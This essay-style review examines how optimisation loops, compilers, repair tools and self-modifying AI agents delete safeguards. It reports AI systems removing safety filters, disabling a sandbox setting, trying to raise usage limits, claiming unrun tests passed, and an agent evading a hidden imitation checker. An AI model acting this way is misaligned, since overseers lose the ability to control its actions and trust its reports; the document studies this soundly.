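An engineer who knows about disconnected sensors can avoid all this with one test that contains an old reading. So many random tests are needed only to make up for the lack of that knowledge.

### Selection against costly filters

Many self-modifying programs keep a population of versions and build on the ones that score best. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can remove safety filters from agents that redesign their own structure. A filter that adds delay, or rejects some outputs that would have scored well, lowers the score, a penalty Lin and colleagues call a "safety tax". Versions without the filter therefore have an advantage, and selection spreads them even though the agent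 never decides to bypass its safeguards.

A self-modifying agent can come to favour removing a safeguard that lowers its measured success rate only slightly. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks without a filter, and the filter wrongly rejects one correct answer in 50, which lowers the rate to 58.8%. If each version attempts 100 tasks and chance affects the two results independently, the unfiltered version scores higher in about 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. One comparison is weak evidence of which version is better, but a loop that makes many such comparisons will favour the unfiltered version.

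A rewrite intended for another purpose can remove the filter. For example, a proposal to merge two steps of a workflow might leave out the filter between them. The acceptance test then compares the two versions' total scores, where the loss of the filter shows up only as a higher score.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to two choices that designers make before the loop starts. The measure of fitness may reward speed or task success without counting lost protection, and this bias affects every later generation. The search may also include versions without safety modules because nobody ruled them out. Lin and colleagues note that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits a coding agent's source code, the scaffold's safety properties have no special status among the properties of the code.

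This part of the paper is an argument about incentives and does not measure how often filters disappear. The argument holds only if some step produces a version without the filter and that version's gain is large enough to meet the acceptance rule. If the filter catches mistakes that the tests count, it will raise the score, and selection will favour keeping it. Compilers and program-repair tools offer measured cases of automated deletion, though they work differently from an evolving population of agents.

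### When an omitted safeguard survives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources. Another NeurIPS reviewer made the same complaint about their "strict increase" assumptions in general. If a safeguard uses no resources, lowering it releases nothing that the machine could use elsewhere, and the proof fails. Suppose a second processor compared the age of each reading with the limit while the first did other work. The check would add no time, so an acceptance test that requires a higher score would reject its deletion. The check could still be lost by accident, because a later rewrite that moved the program to a single processor might drop it without lowering the score.

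A safeguard can also survive because it improves something the score does count. Wang and Huang (2026) call this free-riding in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their example, reasoning effort improves both accuracy and coherence, so measuring one gives some support to the other. If the age check also filtered out noisy readings that spoiled the temperature score, removing it would lower the score. This would protect the check only while the score depended on it. The program could still replace it with a noise filter that needs less computation, has no age test and gives the same score.

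One might also hope that the language model proposing the rewrites gives safety some weight of its own, whatever the score contains. Wang and Huang's model covers this case. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that workers shift effort from tasks their employer finds hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives each quality this weight:

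```
measured:    λ·r + (1 − λ)·w
unmeasured:        (1 − λ)·w
```

Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its reward in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than it should, and puts in less whenever its allocation and the ideal one both give every quality some effort and the returns to effort are the same for all qualities.

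Suppose two qualities are equally important, with w and r both equal to 1, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each gets half the budget. With λ at 0.5, the measured quality gets 80% and the unmeasured one 20%. An agent's own regard for safety therefore reduces the neglect but doesn't end it. In a rewrite loop, this regard can influence which changes the model proposes, but an acceptance test that compares only scores is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

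Russell's observation is also less certain when the objective has a modest target. The AI Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives the example of an AI that makes widgets. It gains from taking over the industry if its goal is to make as many widgets as possible, but ordinary efficient production seems to be enough if its goal is to make 15. Similarly, a heater score that gave full marks to any response under 25 ms would remove the reward for saving 2 ms, as long as the controller always stayed under the limit.

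The post goes on to argue that modest targets can still be dangerous. If the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected value is

−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)²

Even if v averages 15, the AI gains by making it vary less, and might seize control of its suppliers to do so. In the heater, a target of exactly 20 ms could penalise the age check if the time it took varied between commands. A threshold with room to spare gives the AI less reason to remove the check than an exact target does.

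The harm an imperfect score does also depends on how its errors behave. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the score as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and study what happens to the goal as one selects for higher scores. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising at about 80% of the rate of the score. In another of their cases, where extreme discrepancies are much more common and tend to go with a poor result on the goal, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that in the worst cases of this kind the expected goal can fall without limit.

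The heater does not fit neatly into either case. Its score differs very little from the household's real interests on most commands and enormously on the command that starts a fire. This pattern resembles the harmful case, but those results concern candidates chosen for extreme scores, and the shortened heater program is chosen for a gain of only 10%.

### Adding the safeguard to the score

The natural fix is to make the score count what the safeguard does. A term that rewards the presence of an age check would also reward a check with MAX_AGE set to ten years, which never refuses anything. A term that penalises acting on old readings is better, provided the tests contain some. If designers put an old reading in one test out of 100, the shorter program saves 200 ms of test time for each old reading it wrongly accepts, so any penalty equivalent to more than 200 ms keeps the check in place.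 The penalty can be much smaller than the 20,000 ms in real use because old readings are 100 times as frequent in the tests.

This protects one safeguard. Suppose the controller also has a 1 ms step that keeps the heater from switching on and off so rapidly that it wears out its relay, the switch that carries the current. The score has no term for wear, so the same loop can delete that step. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the repair has increased J by one, but their theorems hold for every J smaller than L.

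*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a larger hypothetical example, in which a highly capable coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages fall but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. To keep passing the tests, it also alters the simulator. An agent that does not represent the purpose of the thresholds might loosen them in an innocent attempt at improvement, but altering the simulator is reward hacking.

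Designers could change the score to rule out this particular failure. Marklund and colleagues accept that they can typically do so for any failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They support this with a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain if a very capable agent is to be safe:

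bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that such an agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The paper suggests that the total for its coding agent could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. D is 2.3 bits when the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01. If p is one in a million, the requirement is then about 290 kilobytes. The much larger figure comes from assuming that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other, although an extension allows for groups of outcomes with the same value. Human preferences have more structure. Someone who objects to a fire caused by a disconnected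 sensor will also object to one caused by a faulty relay, and a penalty for fires would cover both if the tests could detect the risk.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can improve on the starting point even when the objective is imperfect. For a rewrite loop, this suggests stopping before the search starts to make gains by removing protective parts. But the proof doesn't give designers a way to calculate that point for a real system, and the search might remove the age check first because doing so is an easy saving.

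Listing what to count also gets harder as a system grows. Wang and Huang assume that each of an agent's tools adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs add another, such as whether one tool handles the other's output correctly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210. They prove that the share of qualities covered by evaluation falls towards zero unless the resources for evaluation grow at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

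They reject the reply that one overall score could cover everything, because a single number compresses all the qualities together. That objection seems too strong, because in their own model the designers' true objective is also a single number. An overall score would work if it gave every quality the right weight. The heater's score could be one number and still protect the relay, but someone or something would first have to recognise that the relay can wear out.

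## Compilers and repair tools that delete checks

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program, partly by removing steps that do not affect what it computes, and some of these steps are safeguards. Researchers have measured these removals in detail and have found similar ones in tools that repair programs automatically.

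### A deleted null-pointer check

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer is one that points to nothing. In 2009 a Linux driver called TUN, which lets ordinary programs act as network devices, contained these lines (simplified):

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;    /* read memory through the pointer */
if (!tun)                     /* is the pointer null? */
    return POLLERR;           /* if so, stop with an error */
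```

The programmer had put the check one line too late. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, describe how gcc, a widely used compiler for the C language, turned this small mistake into a serious one:

1. The first line reads memory through the pointer `tun`. The C standard does not define what happens if a program does this with a null pointer.
2. The standard lets a compiler assume that a program never does anything undefined, so gcc can treat `tun` as not null on the first line.
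3. Nothing changes `tun` before the second line, so it is still not null there.
4. The test `!tun` can therefore never be true, and gcc removes both the test and the error return as dead code.

Usually the missing check would not have mattered, because the kernel forbids access to memory address zero and the first line would have stopped the process. But an attacker who made that memory accessible could get past the first line, and the compiled driver no longer contained the check that would have blocked the attack. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), an entry in a public database of security flaws, the problem affected Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 and let local users gain extra privileges. In 2020, researchers at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, broke out of the Chrome browser's protective sandbox by exploiting the absence of a null-pointer check that a compiler had deleted.

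Wang and colleagues built a tool called Stack to find other checks at risk. It runs an optimiser twice on the same code, first without assuming that the program never does anything undefined, and then with that assumption. It reports any code that disappears only in the second run, because the assumption led to its removal. Between July 2012 and March 2013, developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs it had found. Stack also reported such code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in Debian, a version of Linux.

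Not all of these 3,471 packages have security holes. In the database program Postgres, for example, the tool produced 68 reports. Developers promptly fixed the code behind 9 after Wang and colleagues showed how to crash the database. Another 29 concerned checks that at least one existing compiler discarded, and 26 concerned "time bombs", checks that no compiler in the study removed yet. The other 4 concerned redundant checks that a compiler could safely delete.

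A check that survives one version of a compiler can be deleted by a later one. Wang and colleagues tested six vulnerable checks with several versions of gcc. The version from 2001 removed one, and the version from 2013 removed five. Newer versions can infer more about the values a variable may take, so they find more code that looks unnecessary. Better inference about what a program does can therefore lead to more checks being deleted if the compiler has no information about what they are for.

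Compiler writers reply that the language rules permit these deletions and that programmers should fix their "broken code". *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same disagreement, in which compiler developers expect people to follow the language rules strictly, while programmers may wrongly assume their code is secure. The compiler writers have a point in the TUN case, because the source code did contain a mistake.

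### A deleted password wipe

A compiler can also remove protection from code that contains no mistake. Programs that handle passwords often overwrite them after use, so that anyone who later gets into the memory finds only zeros. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, give an example much like this one:

```
char pwd[64];
fgets(pwd, sizeof(pwd), stdin);    /* read the password */
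/* ... calculate a hash of it ... */
memset(pwd, 0, sizeof(pwd));       /* overwrite it with zeros */
return hash;
```

The compiler finds useless work by checking whether any later instruction reads each value the program writes. Nothing reads `pwd` after the function overwrites it with zeros, and under the rules of C the array no longer exists once the function returns. The last write is therefore a "dead store", which gcc removes by default when optimisation is on. The function still returns the right hash, a scrambled form of the password, but the password itself stays in memory.

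Computer scientists have formally proved that removing dead stores is correct. D'Silva and colleagues explain how an optimisation can be proved correct and still remove security. An optimisation is correct if an observer cannot tell the optimised program from the original, so correctness depends on what the observer can see. They describe an observer with two functions: vis(s) is true if any part of the program's state s is visible, and obs(s) is what the observer sees of it. Two versions of a program are equivalent if they can produce the same sequences of observations.

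The usual proofs define a program's state as the language standard does, so a local variable's value no longer exists once its function returns. In a real computer, the 64 bytes keep their contents until something overwrites them. If obs included those bytes, the version without the wipe would differ from the version with it, and the proof would fail. The correctness rule corresponds to the measured objective in a rewrite loop, and the programmer's wish for clean memory is part of only the intended objective.

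Protection can disappear even when the check itself survives. In another example from D'Silva and colleagues, a program loads a secret value only if it is running with the right privileges. A compiler that treats this as the common case may load the secret first and erase it afterwards if the privileges are missing. The final result is the same, but the secret is now briefly in memory in every run. D'Silva and colleagues use these examples to show what the rules allow, and did not measure how often such cases occur.

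Finding such losses afterwards is difficult. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a computer can check whether dead-store removal is correct in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently), but no general method can decide whether the removal has introduced a new leak. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method very probably doesn't exist. Deng and Namjoshi therefore designed an algorithm that removes dead stores only when it can establish that doing so is secure.

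### Repairs that consist of a deletion

Automatic repair tools are closer to the rewrite loop, because they propose changes and keep those that pass a set of tests. At least one of these tests fails at the start because of the fault to be repaired. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined proposed repairs (patches) that three such tools had reported as successful. They reran the tests, judged whether each patch that passed fixed the fault, and counted the patches that had the same effect as a single deletion, including those that simply made a function or program stop early.

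| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches did not even produce the right output on their own tests. The tools had accepted them because some test scripts checked very little. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

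About 90% of the patches that did pass were equivalent to a deletion, and some of them deleted security checks. According to Qi and colleagues, this happened when a programmer had written a check that sometimes rejected valid input. The tests included an input that the check wrongly rejected but none that it rightly rejected, so removing the check was enough to pass every test. In libtiff, the deleted code guarded against integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space that holds it. Removing it brought back an old vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code.

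The heater's age check could disappear in the same way. If the sensor's clock ran slow, the check would reject some fresh readings. A repair tool with one test for that fault and none with an old reading could make the tests pass by deleting the check.

Qi and colleagues wrote a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality, to find out how much the more complicated tools added. It found passing patches for 27 of 105 faults and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools. Removing something was the right repair in those three cases, and some incorrect deletions had benefits too. For example, one patch removed a check that stopped a web server from starting whenever its configuration file contained an unknown setting.

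Debloating tools delete code to make a program smaller and give attackers less to exploit. A tool may run the program on sample inputs and remove any code that none of the runs used. This can remove safeguards, because code that responds to a rare danger is unlikely to run on the samples. The heater program compares the reading's age with the limit on every command, but it runs `refuse()` only when the reading is too old. A tool that removed unused lines one by one could therefore delete the call to `refuse()` and keep the comparison. The check would still take most of the 2 ms, but the controller would no longer refuse commands based on old readings.

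### Language models editing other people's code

A compiler that follows the C standard could not delete the heater's age check, because handling an old reading is well-defined behaviour and removing the check would change what the program does on 1 command in 10,000. A language model has no such restriction. *ECO* (2025), which describes an optimiser for the code in large data centres, presents this as an advantage. Compilers can make only changes that they can prove correct, whereas language models can often work out what a developer intended from the surrounding code and comments. A model may therefore keep a check that a compiler would delete, or delete one that a compiler must keep.

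Requests for faster code seem particularly risky. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten secure pieces of code and had it revise each one ten times in a row without human review. Requests for faster code that did the same job led to 124 vulnerabilities, including 37 critical ones, more than for any other type of instruction. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, 29 of them critical, and requests for better security led to 38, 7 of them critical.

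In one sequence, the code began with a safe function for allocating memory. To gain speed, GPT-4o removed the function's bounds checking in the first round, which had kept the program within the memory set aside for it. Later rounds added more memory errors. But the totals cover every kind of vulnerability and don't separate those caused by deleting a check from those caused by faulty new code.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, came closer to measuring lost checks. They started with 24 short programs in Python and Java, each with its defences in place and between 5 and 20 tests. Models then revised the programs for ten rounds, under instructions to add features, improve speed, strengthen security or make vaguer improvements. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for hidden security problems, such as missing defensive code, before and after. The results below are for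 GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model:

| Rule for keeping a revision | Sequences that ended with more hidden security problems | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Must pass the tests | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Security scanner must find nothing new | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests and scanner together | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system, with protected elements | 2.1% | 58,216 |

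The scanner looked for known dangerous patterns in the code without running it. One model, asked to "simplify the code", deleted a function that validated user input. The remaining database queries still had a safe form, so two scanners reported no new problems. Another model, told to improve performance, replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded every error.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner made matters worse because a model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. Their figures don't support this explanation, because the scanned sequences changed slightly fewer lines than the unprotected ones. The percentages are consistent with 96 sequences for each rule, so the scanner and the unprotected baseline differ by about 8 sequences, which could be chance. The evidence that tests and scanners failed to prevent the losses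 is stronger than the evidence that they added to them.

The full system did much better because it also looked for the safeguards themselves. It listed functions with names such as `validate_` or `auth`, and checks that stood between user input and a sensitive operation such as a database query. It rejected any revision that lost a critical item on the list. This made editing harder. In a separate comparison, task completion fell from 100% without protection to about 77% with the full system. The heater's age check has no such name, so the system might miss it unless someone had listed the heater command as a sensitive operation.

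Studies of everyday coding look more reassuring. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 proposals by coding agents to refactor open-source software, or reorganise its code without changing what it does. A security scanner found new problems in 119 of 2,528 files (4.7%), mostly risky habits rather than severe flaws. But a scanner that finds dangerous code can easily miss the absence of protective code, as it did with the deleted validation function. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security work often strengthens input validation, authentication or error handling.

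Results for repairs vary by model. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 write patches for more than 20,000 reported software issues. Llama's patches introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the developers' own patches for the same issues introduced 12. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, patches from the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers' patches introduced 2. These figures count flaws that a patch added, whether or not the patch deleted a check.

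An AI repair agent can also pass its tests by adding a check in the wrong place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. A wrong number in one part of the program caused another part to misread a list of arguments. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported crash but left the wrong number in place. A similar operation could therefore still trigger the fault, and some inputs silently gave wrong results.

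### How engineers responded

After the TUN flaw and similar flaws, Linux developers began compiling the kernel with the gcc option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which tells the compiler to keep null pointer checks. Other options change what gcc assumes about numbers or addresses that grow too large. Wang and colleagues point out that these options slow programs down, are specific to gcc, and do not cover every kind of undefined behaviour. Lowering the overall optimisation level does not reliably preserve checks either, because some compilers discard them even at the lowest level.

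Compilers could also warn programmers about the checks they delete. In a message to a security mailing list soon after the flaw became public, Sabin (2009) asked why gcc did not at least warn programmers when it found a null-pointer check that seemed useless. A compiler deletes a great deal of code that really is useless, so warning about every deletion would make the important warnings hard to find. Stack's two runs are a way to separate those from the rest. By 2015, according to D'Silva and colleagues, gcc and Clang, another C compiler, warned about some uses of undefined behaviour but not all.

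Microsoft provides a function for wiping memory, `SecureZeroMemory()`, which compilers must not optimise away. Programmers can also mark a variable as `volatile`, which tells the compiler to carry out every read and write of it. D'Silva and colleagues note that programmers often misuse this keyword and that compilers have sometimes handled it incorrectly. Turning off optimisation altogether would avoid the problem, but can make a program about five times slower.

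These measures tell the compiler which operation to preserve. They don't depend on any information about passwords or attackers, but the programmer has to know that the compiler might otherwise delete the wipe. A wipe written with the ordinary `memset()` is not protected.

Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests by correcting the faulty test scripts and adding tests that exposed the bad patches. They then reran GenProg on the faults it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After the researchers added one more test for each of these two faults, it produced none. The tests now blocked the harmful deletions, but GenProg still found no correct repair, perhaps partly because the changes it could make seldom included one.

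Newer repair tools also have much lower success rates under stronger tests. The three best agents in Shen and colleagues' study were credited with fixing over 97% of vulnerabilities when the only test was the input that caused the original crash. Their success rate fell to 75–82% when the tests included more crashing inputs, and to about half when the program also had to behave correctly on ordinary inputs. The drop might be smaller for a more typical set of vulnerabilities, because every vulnerability in this benchmark had its cause somewhere other than where the program crashed.

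It can be hard to decide what a stronger test should require. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. Another method generated new inputs, compared each patched program with the developers' version, and found suspicious differences in 260. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour does not by itself show whether the developers intended the original behaviour.

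### Where the comparison with self-modifying AI fails

Compilers follow fixed rules and do not rewrite themselves. A particular version of gcc makes the same deletions each time it compiles the same source code with the same settings, so engineers can study its behaviour and publish a list of the checks it removes. A language model may propose a different deletion each time it is given the same code.

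A compiler also does not change the source code. The TUN driver's source still contained the null-pointer check, so compiling it again with the right option would keep the check in the finished program. But a self-modifying program changes the code its next version starts from, so recovering a deleted check requires an older copy and someone who knows to look for the check.

Repair tools change the source code of other programs and leave their own unchanged. The ten-round experiments resemble self-modification more closely because each revision starts from the previous one, but the losses did not affect the model doing the editing. In experiments where programs edit their own code, a bad change can also make the program worse at judging or repairing the next change.

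GenProg came close to this by accident. Some of its patches changed the interpreter that runs PHP programs, and the script that tested these patches was also written in PHP. GenProg's test system ran the script on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass. Of the 196 PHP patches that GenProg had reported as successful, only 29 passed when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly.

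## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Eurisko is an early example of a program that damaged its own code while trying to improve it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976, and it learned by inventing rules of thumb, or heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's work on subjects including a naval war game, chip design and programming in Lisp, the language he wrote it in.

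Eurisko kept lists of possible tasks. In each round it chose a promising task, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded the results. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which changed with its record. Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so one heuristic could rewrite another. He also stored the main control loop and about half of Eurisko's own functions in this format, so Eurisko could edit those too, but its edits to the control loop always caused bugs.

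### Conditions that Eurisko removed

Some of Eurisko's tests consisted of several conditions joined by AND. To make such a test apply more widely, Eurisko sometimes removed one or two of the conditions, and the shortened test often caused errors when it ran. Two lines in the style of the heater program show how this can happen:

```
if has_reading(sensor) and latest(sensor) < target:
if age(reading) <= MAX_AGE and reading < target:
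```

Lisp evaluates conditions from left to right and stops at the first false one, so the top line never looks up the latest reading of a sensor that has none. If its first condition is removed, the lookup runs and the program fails. In the bottom line, either condition could come first. Removing the age condition causes no error, but the controller starts acting on old readings.

Eurisko learned from these errors and added a heuristic that removing conditions is likely to work well only where their order does not matter. This heuristic would protect the top line, but it would also mark the age check in the bottom line as a good candidate for removal. Eurisko could not learn from these errors about conditions whose removal causes no error.

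In another case, Eurisko replaced AND with OR in the condition that tested whether a heuristic might be relevant. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko detected this from its records, so it deleted the new version and wrote a rule against making the same replacement again.

Eurisko also had a rule that if one function could often take the place of another and used less time or memory, it should be used wherever possible. Two common tests of equality in Lisp are EQUAL, which compares the contents of two objects, and the faster EQ, which checks only whether they are the same object in memory and so treats two separate but identical lists as different. Lenat described using EQ for EQUAL, and a similar shortcut for joining lists, as "fast but sometimes wrong". When Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most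 of the changes introduced bugs, although a few were improvements. The same rule would delete the heater's age check, because the program without it is faster and can nearly always take the place of the original.

These cases resemble the loss of an unrecognised safeguard, because Eurisko changed the form of a test without any record of what each condition was for. Lenat also found that Eurisko programmed successfully only when it edited functions he had divided into small, labelled pieces. Each label specified what the piece should look like, what it was for and how long it should take to run. Lenat reported that changes to these pieces almost always made sense, while changes to a large block of unlabelled code almost never did. This supports the idea that a program needs a record of what its parts are for, but Lenat gives no counts, and the labelled pieces were also smaller, which may have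 made them easier to change safely.

### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko invented, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it closely. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was reward hacking rather than the loss of a safeguard, because H59's worth rose through an accident in how Eurisko assigned credit, without any real contribution. Nothing suggests that H59 represented the purpose of the worth scores. Lenat found this kind of reward hacking hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

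During what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced another heuristic, which was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted was this one, since it was itself machine-made. Otherwise Eurisko could have lost the rules it had learned from its own mistakes, because the heuristic applied to every machine-made rule regardless of what the rule did.

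Lenat's examples are anecdotes, and he also filtered the results. While Eurisko designed fleets for the war game, he reviewed its heuristics about every 12 hours of running time and removed those he considered invalid. His paper therefore cannot show how many damaging rules would have survived without his review.

### Limits dropped for "simplification"

Forty years later, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model to do the rewriting. Their system starts with a short program called an improver, which asks the model for better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. One round is

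I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

where I(t) is the improver after round t, L is the language model, and û is the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. The model's weights never change. On a puzzle that involved finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, average performance rose over the first few rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 and fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

The improver had limits on how often it could call the model, how many answers it could request per call and how often it could use the scoring function. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote these limits into the improver's own instructions, but GPT-4 often left them out of its revisions for "simplification". When nothing else enforced the limits, most of the new programs kept to them at first. Programs that ignored them scored better, however, so the improver selected those. The researchers then moved the limits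 into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that GPT-4 was revising.

A limit of this kind is a safeguard against runaway costs. As with the heater, ignoring it brought a real gain, since more calls produced better solutions, and the score left out the extra cost. It is less clear that GPT-4 failed to recognise what the limits were for, because the purpose of a limit on calls is fairly obvious. A model might give "simplification" as its reason whether it saw the limits as clutter or ignored them to make more calls.

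At least one proposed program went further and tried to create a new connection to the language model with higher limits. Tidying up the code is unlikely to produce such a change, so it looks like a deliberate attempt to get around the limits.

The same system also produced a clear case of reward hacking. Some code returned its predictions in an unexpected format, so the scoring function miscalculated their accuracy as over 1,000%. The predictions were no better, and no safeguard was missing.

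### A sandbox switched off

Zelikman and colleagues then tested a more explicit safeguard. They added a sandbox, which limits what code can do while the system is testing it, and a setting that kept the sandbox on. They had each model produce 10,000 revisions of the original improver and 10,000 of a version that contained a warning not to change the setting. They searched the revisions for text that turned the setting off or used a command that could run code outside the sandbox. The table gives the number of revisions in each 10,000 that contained such text, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

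| Model | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 (31–57) | 46 (35–61) |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 (7–21) | 17 (11–27) |

For GPT-4, the rate was 0.42% without the warning and 0.46% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With samples of this size, a warning that halved the rate would have produced a statistically significant drop about 75% of the time, so the warning probably helped little, if at all. The researchers found no mention of anything malicious in the models' plans. The reason given in the comments about removing the sandbox was efficiency or something similar.

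The setting had the word "sandbox" in its name, so GPT-4 had a good clue to its purpose. GPT-4 also switched the setting off more than twice as often as the less capable GPT-3.5, and one would expect the opposite if poor understanding were the main cause. But GPT-4 tended to write more complex programs, and may have changed more lines of every kind.

The experiment lacked an important control, a harmless setting with the same warning, so nobody knows how often GPT-4 would have changed one. If it altered any given setting in about 0.4% of revisions, the result would be evidence of careless editing and would reveal little about how it treats sandboxes in particular. The warning also gave no reason for the prohibition, so the experiment did not test how the model would respond to an explanation.

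The text search could have counted harmless uses of the command and missed other ways around the sandbox. Every revision started from the original improver, and none went through further rounds of selection, so the rates do not measure how often a rewrite loop would keep such a change. Both models are several generations old.

### Markers that a hidden checker needed

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to a coding agent that edits its own source code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and collected its descendants in an archive. Each round has four steps:

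1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent could change its tools, prompts and ways of working, but not the language model, the archive or the method of choosing parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software issues, up from 20%. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but an agent can lose a safeguard without behaving in either way.

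In a separate run, they used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude. When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its results instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the agent's code wrote markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If Claude imitated a tool call, it would tend to copy the markers into its own text, and a checker searched that text for them. The researchers hid the checker from the agent while it was editing itself, and told it not to change the markers. Each new agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point if the checker found no imitation and, in that case, up to 1 more if every call to Claude used tools.

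In this 150-round run, Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points per task and had made some real progress. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried ways to deal with imaginary tool calls, such as deleting them from Claude's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the original agent, but had not solved the problem. Its second edit replaced the markers with a neater format that still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but the checker could no longer detect imitations. A comment in the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers".

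Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking", a term that means much the same as reward hacking. The label fits the result, since the agent earned a perfect score without fixing the fault, but the agent's reason for making the edit is unclear. The markers' purpose depended on a checker that the agent could not see. A programmer who did not know about the checker would see the markers as a clumsy way of keeping a log, and replacing them as a natural improvement. The agent may therefore have removed a safeguard it did not recognise, and then been rewarded for doing so.

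The agent had been told to leave the markers alone, which counts against an innocent explanation. But this was another prohibition that it could have read narrowly, since its edit stopped the markers from being written to the record without altering the markers themselves. The researchers also report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checker, which suggests that some agents disabled it because they knew how it worked. They give no figures for this comparison, and it cannot show what happened in agent 114, which might have guessed that the markers had something to do with detection.

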